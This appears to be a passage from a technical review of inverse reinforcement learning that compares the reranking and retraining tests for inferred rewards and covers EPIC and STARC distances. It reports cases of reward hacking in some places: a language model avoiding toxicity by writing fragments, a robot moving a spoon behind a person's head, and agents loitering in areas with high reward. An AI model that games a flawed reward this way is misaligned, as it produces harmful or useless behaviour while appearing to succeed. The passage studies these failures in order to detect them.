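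For reranking, each trained policy wrote 16 solutions to a question, and the reward chose one. This was more accurate than choosing at random in 26 of 27 combinations of model, question set and form of reward. In the other, it was one point less accurate.

### A reward that ranks well after training badly

The most revealing result comes from Qwen2.5-7B, a model made by Alibaba, on GSM8K. Supervised fine-tuning produced a model that answered 70.1 per cent of the questions correctly. Fanconi and colleagues used this model as a second source of solutions to rerank, so the three forms of the reward can be compared on the same material. These are the percentages of correct answers:

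| Form of reward | Policy trained with it | Same policy, best of 16 | Fine-tuned model, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 85.8% | 88.8% | 81.4% |
| Interval | 78.8% | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| Dense | 38.4% | 55.7% | 81.2% |

The dense reward reranked the fine-tuned model's solutions almost as well as the sparse reward did. But the policy trained with the dense reward answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as the one trained with the sparse reward, and far fewer than the fine-tuned model. The reranking results alone gave no reason to expect this.

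Majority voting, which needs no reward, scored 85.7 per cent by choosing the most common answer among the fine-tuned model's 16 solutions. None of the three rewards scored as high when used to pick a single solution. With only two solutions, the rewards gained 5 to 6 points, while voting gained almost nothing.

Fanconi and colleagues attribute the trouble with dense rewards to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the training signal noisy. They also found that the inferred reward sometimes rose during training without a lasting improvement in correct answers, and that this happened more often with denser rewards.

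Another possible cause is that they combined the token scores differently in the two uses. Training used a plain average, while reranking used a discount of 0.95 that gave later tokens more weight. Suppose one solution has 200 tokens and goes wrong near the end, so that the critic gives 2 to each of the first 180 tokens and −3 to each of the last 20. A second solution is correct but gets only 1 for every token. If each token counts 0.95 times as much as the next one, the scores are:

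| How the token scores are combined | Wrong solution | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, as in dense training | 1.5 | 1 |
| More weight on later tokens, as in reranking | −1.2 | 1 |
| Last token only, as in the sparse form | −3 | 1 |

The same critic would reinforce the wrong solution in training and choose the correct one in reranking. Whether this happened with Qwen2.5-7B is unknown, but the possibility means that the experiment didn't use exactly the same function for both.

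Co-training is a more serious complication. After a warm-up for the critic, R-AIRL updated the critic and the policy together for 400 steps, so the policy learned from a reward that kept changing, while reranking used the finished one. The figure of 38.4 per cent shows that this process failed, but not how well a policy retrained on the finished dense reward would do. Fanconi and colleagues didn't run that test. They tested transfer by using interval rewards from two other models to rerank the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's solutions, including on question sets those rewards had not been trained on. Accuracy rose in all 18 combinations, by 1.9 to 13 points, but this is also evidence about ranking rather than training.

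The labels also make it harder to claim that R-AIRL learns from demonstrations alone. On GSM8K, where people wrote the demonstrations, agreeing with the expert's final answer is nearly the same as being correct. The labels therefore contain much of the information that a separate answer-checking program would provide, even though the method doesn't need one. When Fanconi and colleagues removed this source of labels with a smaller Qwen model, the trained policy's accuracy fell from 56 to 31 per cent.

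Adding the deliberate errors to the critic's training data raised the reranking gain from 8 points to as much as 18, but left the smaller model's accuracy after training at 56 to 58 per cent. A change to the critic can therefore make it much more useful for reranking without making it noticeably more useful for training.

The dense critic for Qwen2.5-7B was also fairly good at finding mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues inserted one error into each of several correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward from one token to the next. That drop came within one token of the error 47.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent by chance. The critic was trained on similar errors, so this result probably overstates how well it finds natural ones. Its rewards still contained useful information about where reasoning goes wrong, but the training procedure averaged that information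 away.

### Adding a reward for correct answers

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AIRL-S*, treat each reasoning step as one action. Their reference solutions come mainly from the policy itself, filtered to keep those with correct final answers. The discriminator has the same form as in AIRL, with a learned score f and the policy's probability π for the step, so the reward works out as

log(D / (1 − D)) = f − log π.

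Like GAIL's reward, this one would become constant if the policy ever matched the reference solutions. In practice, the policy keeps making mistakes that the filter excludes from the reference set, so the reward remains informative.

The policy learns from a mixture of two objectives:

λ × (inferred-reward objective) + (1 − λ) × (correct-answer objective)

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 160,000 questions with λ = 0.5. Its average score on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming rose from 48.9 to 57.5. Half of the objective rewarded correct answers directly, so this improvement can't be credited to the inferred reward alone. An ablation with different values of λ helps to separate the two. The table gives the percentages of correct answers on competition mathematics (MATH500 and AMC) and basic programming (MBPP):

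| Training signal | MATH500 | AMC | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.0 | 33.7 | 79.4 |
| Correct answers only (λ = 0) | 76.6 | 54.2 | 81.6 |
| Both (λ = 0.5) | 80.2 | 59.0 | 83.3 |
| Inferred reward only (λ = 1) | 79.4 | 57.8 | 80.7 |

The inferred reward alone did better than the correctness reward in mathematics and slightly worse in programming. Some differences are tiny. AMC has only 83 questions, so the gap between 57.8 and 54.2 per cent is three questions, and the mixture beat the inferred reward by one. On MATH500, the inferred reward beat the correctness reward by a more substantial 14 questions out of 500.

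Even with λ = 1, the method depends on checking answers, because the reference solutions are the ones that passed the check. The ablation compares using the check results directly as a reward with using them to select the examples from which a reward is inferred. It suggests that the second approach works at least as well for training in mathematics, but not that the reward could have been inferred without an answer checker.

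Jin and colleagues also used the finished reward to search for solutions with models that had not been trained alongside it. With a weaker mathematics model based on Mistral-7B, sampling and scoring 64 solutions raised accuracy on MATH500 from 28.6 to 46.6 per cent. Most of that gain came from having 64 solutions to combine, since three other scoring models reached 42.2 to 44.2 per cent with the same number of solutions.

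Their usual way of combining solutions is a weighted vote, and adding a constant to every solution's score can change its result. Ordinary best-of-N is unaffected because the same solution still scores highest. In the weighted vote, each solution gets the score of its worst step, and the program adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer. Suppose three solutions reach answer A with a score of 1 each, and one reaches answer B with a score of 2. Answer A wins by 3 to 2. If an equally good inferred reward scores every solution 1.5 lower, the totals are −1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so B wins.

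AIRL-S also doesn't train a new policy on its finished reward. Its evidence for training comes from a policy that learned while the reward was still changing, and its evidence for transfer comes from experiments that used the finished reward with other models only for search.

### Refitting the reward as the policy improves

More recent methods also tend to update the reward during training. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) explain in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* that a discriminator fitted only to the starting policy may keep rewarding features that no longer distinguish the policy's answers from the demonstrations. Their deliberately simple reward, PARED, uses eight properties of an answer, including its length, its topics, and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness.

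PARED shows why recognising an expert's work is different from ranking a model's answers. Wiliński and colleagues fitted one version to demonstrations for adults and another to demonstrations for children. The two versions scored a random demonstration above a random answer from the model 83 and 91 per cent of the time. But the answer they scored highest out of 16 from the same model beat a random alternative in only 58.2 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. The 16 answers were much more like each other than like the demonstrations, so the properties that identified the expert were less useful for choosing among them.

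A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been fine-tuned on the demonstrations beat the original model in 79.0 per cent of comparisons. Further training with PARED raised its win rate to 85.8 per cent, while training on the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings lowered it to 73.8 per cent. Both methods used the same ratings, so the inferred combination of properties mattered. The figures for reranking and training can't be compared directly because the two experiments used different models, separately fitted rewards and different opponents. Wiliński and colleagues also refitted the reward during training, so the result shows that the whole procedure works, but not that the final reward could be used to train a new model.

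*Right in the Right Way* (2026) deals differently with rewards that favour expert-like but wrong answers. A discriminator compares the model's answers with human ones, but its score counts only for answers that pass an automatic check. The discriminator also trains only on answers that pass, so it has to learn what distinguishes human answers from correct machine answers. Like Motional's safety filter, the check removes bad candidates before the inferred reward can give them high scores, but it also does so during training. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) uses no such check. Its only reward is the probability, according to a learned judge, that an answer is the reference answer, and it needs no examples of expert reasoning.

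Wu and colleagues come closer to testing a finished reward. They report that their reward helped to select better answers, gave useful early signals on hard problems, and worked as well as rewards based on checked answers for further training on test questions. These results are promising, but their algorithm also checks final answers while it learns the reward, so it doesn't learn from demonstrations alone.

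Some language-model research still evaluates an inferred reward only by ranking. In an experiment on arithmetic with software tools, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) compares the score of an ideal answer with that of a copy containing one wrong tool name. This tests whether the reward penalizes a small error, but a model in training would make many other kinds of errors.

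### Recovering the reward behind a trained model

IRL can also start with a model that somebody has already trained, and try to infer the reward that shaped it. The formula for training with a KL penalty suggests how. If training multiplies an answer's probability by exp(score/β), up to a constant for each prompt, then

score = β × log(new probability / old probability) + constant.

In the earlier four-plan example with β = 1, training raised plan A's probability from 30 to about 83 per cent and lowered plan B's from 40 to 15 per cent. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are about 1.02 and −0.98, which differ by 2, as do the plans' scores of 8 and 6. The same calculation for the railway short cut would recover its score of 12, not its true value of −20. An auditor could therefore tell that training had rewarded the short cut, but would need other evidence to know that this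 was a mistake.

Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, and an auditor may not have both models' probabilities, so *IR³* works from samples. It trains a separate reward network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set where all the others come from the original model. The constant for each prompt cancels in this comparison, so the method doesn't need to calculate it.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested whether a reward recovered in this way could train another model. They first used a toxicity classifier as the true reward to make two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, less toxic. They then inferred a reward by comparing text from before and after this training, with a loss that penalised preferring the toxic text more heavily. Finally, they trained new models on the inferred reward. In effect,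 this is a retraining test, because the reward was complete before the new training began. These are the percentages of toxic outputs on a standard set of prompts:

| Model | 70 million | 410 million |
|---|---|---|
| Before toxicity training | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| Trained on the true reward | 6.71% | 22.16% |
| Trained on a good inferred reward | 6.15% | 22.29% |
| Trained on a poor inferred reward | 16.51% | 23.60% |

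The good inferred reward worked about as well as the true one. This result is more convincing for the smaller model, because even the true reward hardly changed the larger one. The poor rewards came from models whose original training to reduce toxicity had largely failed. Their text had barely changed, so comparing it with text from before that training gave little information about the reward. Training the smaller model on such a poor reward made it more toxic than it was at the start.

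Joselowitz and colleagues also found that different stages of a single IRL run produced rewards that separated toxic from non-toxic sentences about equally well but gave them very different scores. They see this variety as a strength, because a developer can choose a stricter or more lenient reward. It is also a risk in training, because two rewards that sort sentences equally well can train very different models with the same settings. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, which in the four-plan example was enough to make the railway short cut a common choice instead of a rare one.

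In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) represent this ambiguity with a probability distribution over rewards. They split their comparisons into five rounds and updated the distribution after each. They then froze the average reward and used it to train the original model, so this is another retraining test. With Llama-3.2-1B, rewards from the second round onwards reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which the model avoided toxic language by writing fragments such as "Edit. And".

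Measures of ranking might not have given much warning of the hacking. In a separate comparison, a reward fitted in a single round gave the less toxic of two texts a higher score 76.0 per cent of the time, and one fitted in five rounds did so 75.2 per cent of the time, although the five-round distribution was far narrower. This comparison is only suggestive, because Bou and colleagues don't say that the single-round reward caused the hacking, and they report that accuracy rose over the five rounds.

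They credit the improvement to the shrinking uncertainty. More data is a simpler explanation, since exact Bayesian updating on five parts of the data in turn gives the same distribution as a single update on all of it. A narrow distribution can also be centred on the wrong reward if the model of the expert is wrong. But the variation between plausible rewards did help to identify unfamiliar text. Its correlation with a measure of how far a text lay from the training data was 0.989. An engineer could use this variation to find the answers on which the reward is least reliable before training a model to produce more of them.

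## Which tests show that an inferred reward can train an agent

Researchers test inferred rewards in different ways, and a reward can do well on one test and badly on another. Chen and colleagues trained agents on their inferred rewards in a maze and a simulated kitchen. On two harder tasks, they only checked whether the reward scored good trajectories higher than bad ones. That check is useful evidence that the reward can rank trajectories, but only weak evidence that it can train an agent.

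### Predicting held-out demonstrations

An engineer who has only demonstrations can hold some out when fitting the model, then measure how probable the fitted model makes them. This test takes little compute and can be run without knowing the true reward. But it tests the reward together with a model of the demonstrator, and errors in one can cancel errors in the other.

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues used both this test and retraining in their Arctic shipping study. The table shows the probability each model typically assigned to a ship's actual next move on unfamiliar voyages, and how often new agents trained on the frozen reward reached their destinations.

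| Model | Probability of the actual next move | Arrival rate of new agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves, no training | 15% | 8.9% |
| Weighted sum of features | 17% | 17.5% |
| AIRL, simplified version | 23% | 59.1% |
| AIRL as Fu and colleagues designed it | 24% | 80.9% |
| GAIL's discriminator | 25% | 61.7% |
| Ship-specific reward, original software | 28% | 35.0% |
| Recurrent network that only predicts moves | 44% | – |

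The prediction test has some use, because the reward that predicted worst also trained the worst agents. But the reward that predicted best trained agents that arrived only 35 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points between runs. Fu and colleagues' form of AIRL predicted less well but trained far better agents. A network that used the earlier moves of each voyage predicted better than any of the rewards, but it has no reward function.

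### Ranking held-out trajectories

Another common test counts how often the reward ranks the better of two new trajectories higher. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that this test can be badly misleading. They fitted rewards to 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated robot tasks, using a known true reward to decide which trajectory was better. Then they trained new policies on the finished rewards.

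| Task | Correct rankings on test pairs | Success after training on inferred reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, for example, the inferred reward went wrong because it had learned the spoon's signed distance from the mouth rather than the absolute distance. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, so that d is negative behind it. A reward of −|d| is highest at the mouth, while a reward of −d keeps rising as the spoon moves past it. The two are equal whenever the spoon is in front of the face, as it was in most of the data. But 30 centimetres behind the mouth, −|d| is −30 and −d is +30, so the inferred reward encouraged the robot to move the spoon behind the person's head.

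Tien and colleagues also ruled out the learning algorithm as the cause of the failures. In all three tasks, the failed policy earned a higher return under the inferred reward than the policy trained on the true reward did, so the algorithm had successfully optimized the reward it was given. Some inferred rewards with over 99 per cent ranking accuracy still produced bad policies, and in some cases higher accuracy went with worse performance.

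A new agent starts with random behaviour, so a reward's accuracy on such behaviour matters more for training than its average accuracy. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which predicts robot rewards from camera images, reports that the moments of a random trajectory are much harder to order by reward than those of an expert one, because their rewards differ less. Similar accuracy also doesn't guarantee similar training results. In one control task in *ResponseRank* (2025), two methods produced rewards of similar accuracy, but one consistently trained better policies.

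### Benchmark scores and trained language models

Most of the evidence on whether ranking accuracy predicts training success comes from language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's preferences between answers, then use it to train a language model. These rewards come from comparisons rather than demonstrations, so the results apply to IRL only indirectly.

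Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four. They then had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers written by a single language model. The models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they chose.

Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The language model's average score on nine tasks rose from 54.1 to about 60 with all the reasonably good reward models, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, because they were built from a different base model than the one being trained. Performance also dropped when the reward model had learned from different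 prompts than those used in PPO. They reported the best checkpoint of each run, so a reward that first improved the model and then ruined it would still look good.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the performance of the models trained with them.

The reward variance that Razin and colleagues studied explains part of the gap. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on six reward models and measured the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts. The gain had a correlation of −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers, −0.51 with accuracy on other answers, and 0.83 with reward variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These results don't show that accuracy is generally harmful, because there were only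 six reward models and one was built to rank perfectly but with little variance. With longer training, inaccurate rewards also tend to stop improving the model sooner or make it worse. For best-of-N selection, by contrast, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal.

A ranking error can help training. Suppose an agent tries the best plan 1 per cent of the time, a mediocre plan 30 per cent of the time, and bad plans otherwise. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average reward is −0.44. If the learning signal is again a plan's probability times its advantage over the average, it is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best plan and 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre one. Training initially favours the mediocre plan about 26 times as strongly, and the agent can get stuck on it. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre plan −1, only the best plan is above average,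 and the agent moves directly towards it. The same error would make the ranking worse whenever the best plan is missing from the list.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved that the delay caused by a mediocre plan can be arbitrarily long. They also proposed a measure of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below the language model's current average, since training is unlikely to reinforce those answers. They tested the measure by training four language models with 13 reward models each. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

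Benchmarks don't always predict success at ranking either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its scores had a rank correlation with later performance of only 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, and two older benchmarks had lower correlations.

### The success of the co-trained policy

A good co-trained policy shows that the whole learning process worked at least once, but a co-trained policy's score can overstate or understate how well the finished reward trains new policies. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues ran state-only AIRL in a maze where the policy trained on the true reward scored −5.19 (*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, 2020). AIRL's co-trained policy was almost as good, at −5.43, but new policies trained on the finished reward averaged −27.3.

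By contrast, in the Arctic study's own version of the ship-specific method, the co-trained policy reached its destination on only 4.2 per cent of voyages, worse than moving at random. But new policies trained on the same reward arrived 59.2 per cent of the time.

### Measuring the distance to a known true reward

In a synthetic experiment, the engineer knows the true reward and can compare it with the inferred one directly. Subtracting one from the other, number by number, doesn't show whether they train the same policies. The difference between a reward and its double can be large, even though both train the same policies. It is small between a tiny reward and its negative, which train opposite policies. A useful distance has to ignore differences that don't change the trained policy, such as doubling every reward.

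Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to do this without training a policy. EPIC first removes shaping by replacing each reward with

C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)].

Here A is a random action, and S and S′ are random states drawn independently of each other. Suppose somebody has shaped the reward with a potential Φ whose average is m. The four terms then change by

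γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), γ²m − γΦ(s′), −γm + Φ(s), and −γ²m + γm.

These changes add up to zero, so every shaped version of a reward gives the same C.

The remaining steps use the correlation ρ between the two cleaned rewards over a chosen sample of transitions. Correlation ignores scale and added constants, so it takes care of normalising. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

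Gleave and colleagues compared this distance with the results of retraining, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They took the sample of transitions from an agent that moved at random.

| Reward | EPIC distance from true reward | Return of new policy, same maze | Return of new policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.04 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
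| Fitted to preferences | 0.07 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the learned rewards, a small distance accompanied good policies, even after the wall moved. Gleave and colleagues built the "Mirage" reward by hand to make the test fail. It equals the true reward except near one spot that a random agent rarely visits, where Mirage gives a higher reward than at the goal. Its small distance is as misleading as the high correlation in the railway short cut example. When the sample also included an expert's movements, which often went round the wall, Mirage's distance rose to 0.40.

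State-only AIRL did badly here, although Fu and colleagues had reported that it transferred well in the same kind of maze. Its success evidently depends on implementation details.

The proven limit on regret also depends on the sample:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ).

‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K is large if an optimal policy for either reward often makes moves that are rare in the sample. With 100 junctions, three turns and an even sample of all conceivable transitions, K can be as high as 100² × 3 = 30,000. With γ = 0.9, the limit is then 4.8 million times ‖R‖₂ times D, so even a tiny distance guarantees very little. The limit is much tighter if the sample resembles what the optimal policies do, but the engineer usually doesn't know in advance whether it does. Computing EPIC exactly also requires every transition, which is feasible only in small environments, according to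 *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025).

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC doesn't remove S′-redistribution, the kind of change that swaps the rewards for skidding and crossing safely. Their family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison, removes both this and shaping. One version replaces the reward with

C(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

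where V is the value function of some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. This is the advantage of each action under that policy. Shaping cancels out of an advantage, and averaging over the next state S′ removes redistribution. The next step divides the result by its overall size, and the last step measures how far apart the two normalised rewards are.

For a single choice among three routes, the fixed policy can pick each route equally often, so V is the average return. This example uses the inferred reward from earlier that gives the best route the highest score but gives the other two inaccurate scores.

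| | Route one | Route two | Route three |
|---|---|---|---|
| True return | −10 | −11 | −13 |
| Minus the average | 1.33 | 0.33 | −1.67 |
| Normalised | 0.62 | 0.15 | −0.77 |
| Inferred return | −10 | −500 | −10.1 |
| Minus the average | 163.4 | −326.6 | 163.3 |
| Normalised | 0.41 | −0.82 | 0.41 |

The distance between the two normalised rows is 1.54, on a scale where 2 means opposite rewards. An inferred reward of 0, −2 and −6 would have a distance of zero, because it is the true reward doubled and shifted. Training can still succeed despite the large distance, since an agent that finds the best route loses nothing. The large distance reflects how badly an agent could do if it stopped at some other policy that the inferred reward rates highly.

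Skalse and colleagues make this precise. Whenever the inferred reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, the true return lost by moving from π₁ to π₂ is at most

U × (best possible true return − worst possible true return) × distance,

where U is a constant for the environment. They also prove a lower limit of the same form, with a smaller constant, for at least one such pair of policies. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. EPIC has no such lower limit. The price is that these distances depend on the dynamics, so the engineer must calculate them again if the roads change.

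Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random worlds with 32 states, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC. Estimated distances are less reliable in larger problems. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two rewards that differed only by shaping, although the true distance is zero, probably because of sampling noise. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, but they were too inaccurate to use in the regret formula.

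Both guarantees require the distance between the inferred reward and the true reward. Nobody can calculate this distance outside synthetic experiments, so EPIC and STARC are mainly useful for testing IRL methods on problems where the true reward is known.

### A retraining test that would count

Unlike the other tests, retraining makes rare errors common, and so easier to find. In the four-plan example, sampling from the starting policy would hardly ever reveal the railway short cut, but a few test drives after enough training would.

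A simple retraining test can give the wrong answer. Gleave and colleagues point out that a good reward fails the test if the learning algorithm can't optimise it. A bad reward can also pass if it ranks the best option first and that option stays available. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a similar case, in which a learned reward gave badly distorted values in a new grid world but happened to produce a good policy.

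A convincing test therefore needs more than freezing the reward and training several new policies with different random seeds. The engineer should also repeat the IRL run, as McKinney and colleagues did, because one good reward may be a fluke. It isn't sensible to train a language model from random parameters, but the engineer can start from a base model that played no part in learning the reward. Razin and Malik's results suggest that this requirement is hard to meet.

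McKinney and colleagues trained the new policies with the same algorithm as the co-trained ones. Adding a second algorithm would show whether the reward works only with the algorithm that helped produce it. Each algorithm should also train on the true reward, or on a similar task with a known reward, to show that it can solve this kind of problem. If a new policy fails, the engineer can compare its return under the inferred reward with the expert's, as Tien and colleagues did. A higher return than the expert's suggests that the reward is bad, while a lower one suggests that the algorithm didn't fully optimize the reward.

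Training should continue well beyond the number of steps used to learn the reward, and the engineer should report the whole learning curve. Otherwise, an apparent success may depend on stopping at the right moment. The repaired insulin reward of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues failed under much longer training. In the Arctic study, agents trained on the weighted sum of features at first reached their destinations up to 38.5 per cent of the time, but the rate fell to 17.5 per cent as they learned to loiter in areas with high reward.

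If the engineer claims that the reward transfers, the test must include changed dynamics, which can reveal that the inferred reward is actually an advantage function. A failure in this test needs careful interpretation. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that error in a new environment comes both from the inferred reward and from learning with limited experience of the new transitions. Training another agent on the true reward with the same amount of experience helps to separate these two sources of error.

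The judge of the final behaviour must be independent of the data and models that produced the reward. A judge with the same blind spots would approve behaviour that exploits the reward's errors. The judge also shouldn't help choose which reward or checkpoint to test.

Two baselines show whether training on the reward was worthwhile. The first is a policy that imitates the same demonstrations, which shows how much an agent can learn without a reward. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues compared their imitators with the rewards only on predicting moves, so we don't know whether an imitator would have reached port more often. The second uses the frozen reward to choose the best of several plans from the starting policy. If training does no better than this with similar computation, the results show only that the reward is useful for ranking. Training can also do much worse, as it did with R-AIRL's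 dense reward.

With ten rewards, five policies per reward, two algorithms and two environments, the full test takes 200 training runs, not counting the baselines. None of the retraining experiments described so far includes all of these controls.

### Judging without the true reward

For human goals, somebody has to judge the new policy without a true reward. This is easier than measuring EPIC or STARC distances, because the judge only has to assess what the agent does, not assign a correct number to every transition. How much the judge has to establish depends on what the inferred reward is for. According to Skalse's thesis, a reward used for imitation needn't match the demonstrator's real preferences as long as it helps, but one used to find out what somebody wants must match them closely. Good behaviour in a retraining test is therefore direct evidence that a reward works for imitation,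 but only indirect evidence that it captures what somebody wants.

The most direct substitute is to ask people to compare the new agent's behaviour with the expert's and the baselines', without telling them which is which. The judges should see trajectories from the end of training, including those with the highest inferred returns, where errors are most likely. Measured outcomes such as collisions, arrivals and safety takeovers are harder to dispute, but each covers only part of what people care about.

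Judging every run by hand is expensive, so researchers often use a separate reward model as a stand-in for the truth. Razin and Shang both did this, and Shang and colleagues found similar trends when a GPT model judged the answers instead. Gleave and colleagues show what such a stand-in can guarantee. If its EPIC distance from the true reward is at most ε, then

distance to true reward ≤ distance to stand-in + ε.

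But the engineer needs some information about the true reward to know ε, and a stand-in for the true reward may have the same errors as the inferred reward if it was fitted to similar human data.

McKinney and colleagues suggest checking whether the new policy performs about as well as the co-trained one, which doesn't require knowing the true reward. This check can detect a reward that has lost the information needed to train an untrained policy, provided the co-trained policy is good. In the Arctic study the co-trained policy wasn't good, so matching it would not have shown that the reward could train a good agent.

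Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing rewards that come from different methods or data, on the grounds that a large group of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. Agreement is reassuring when the methods make different assumptions about people. If they all assume the same discount factor or the same kind of rationality, they can all infer the same wrong reward.
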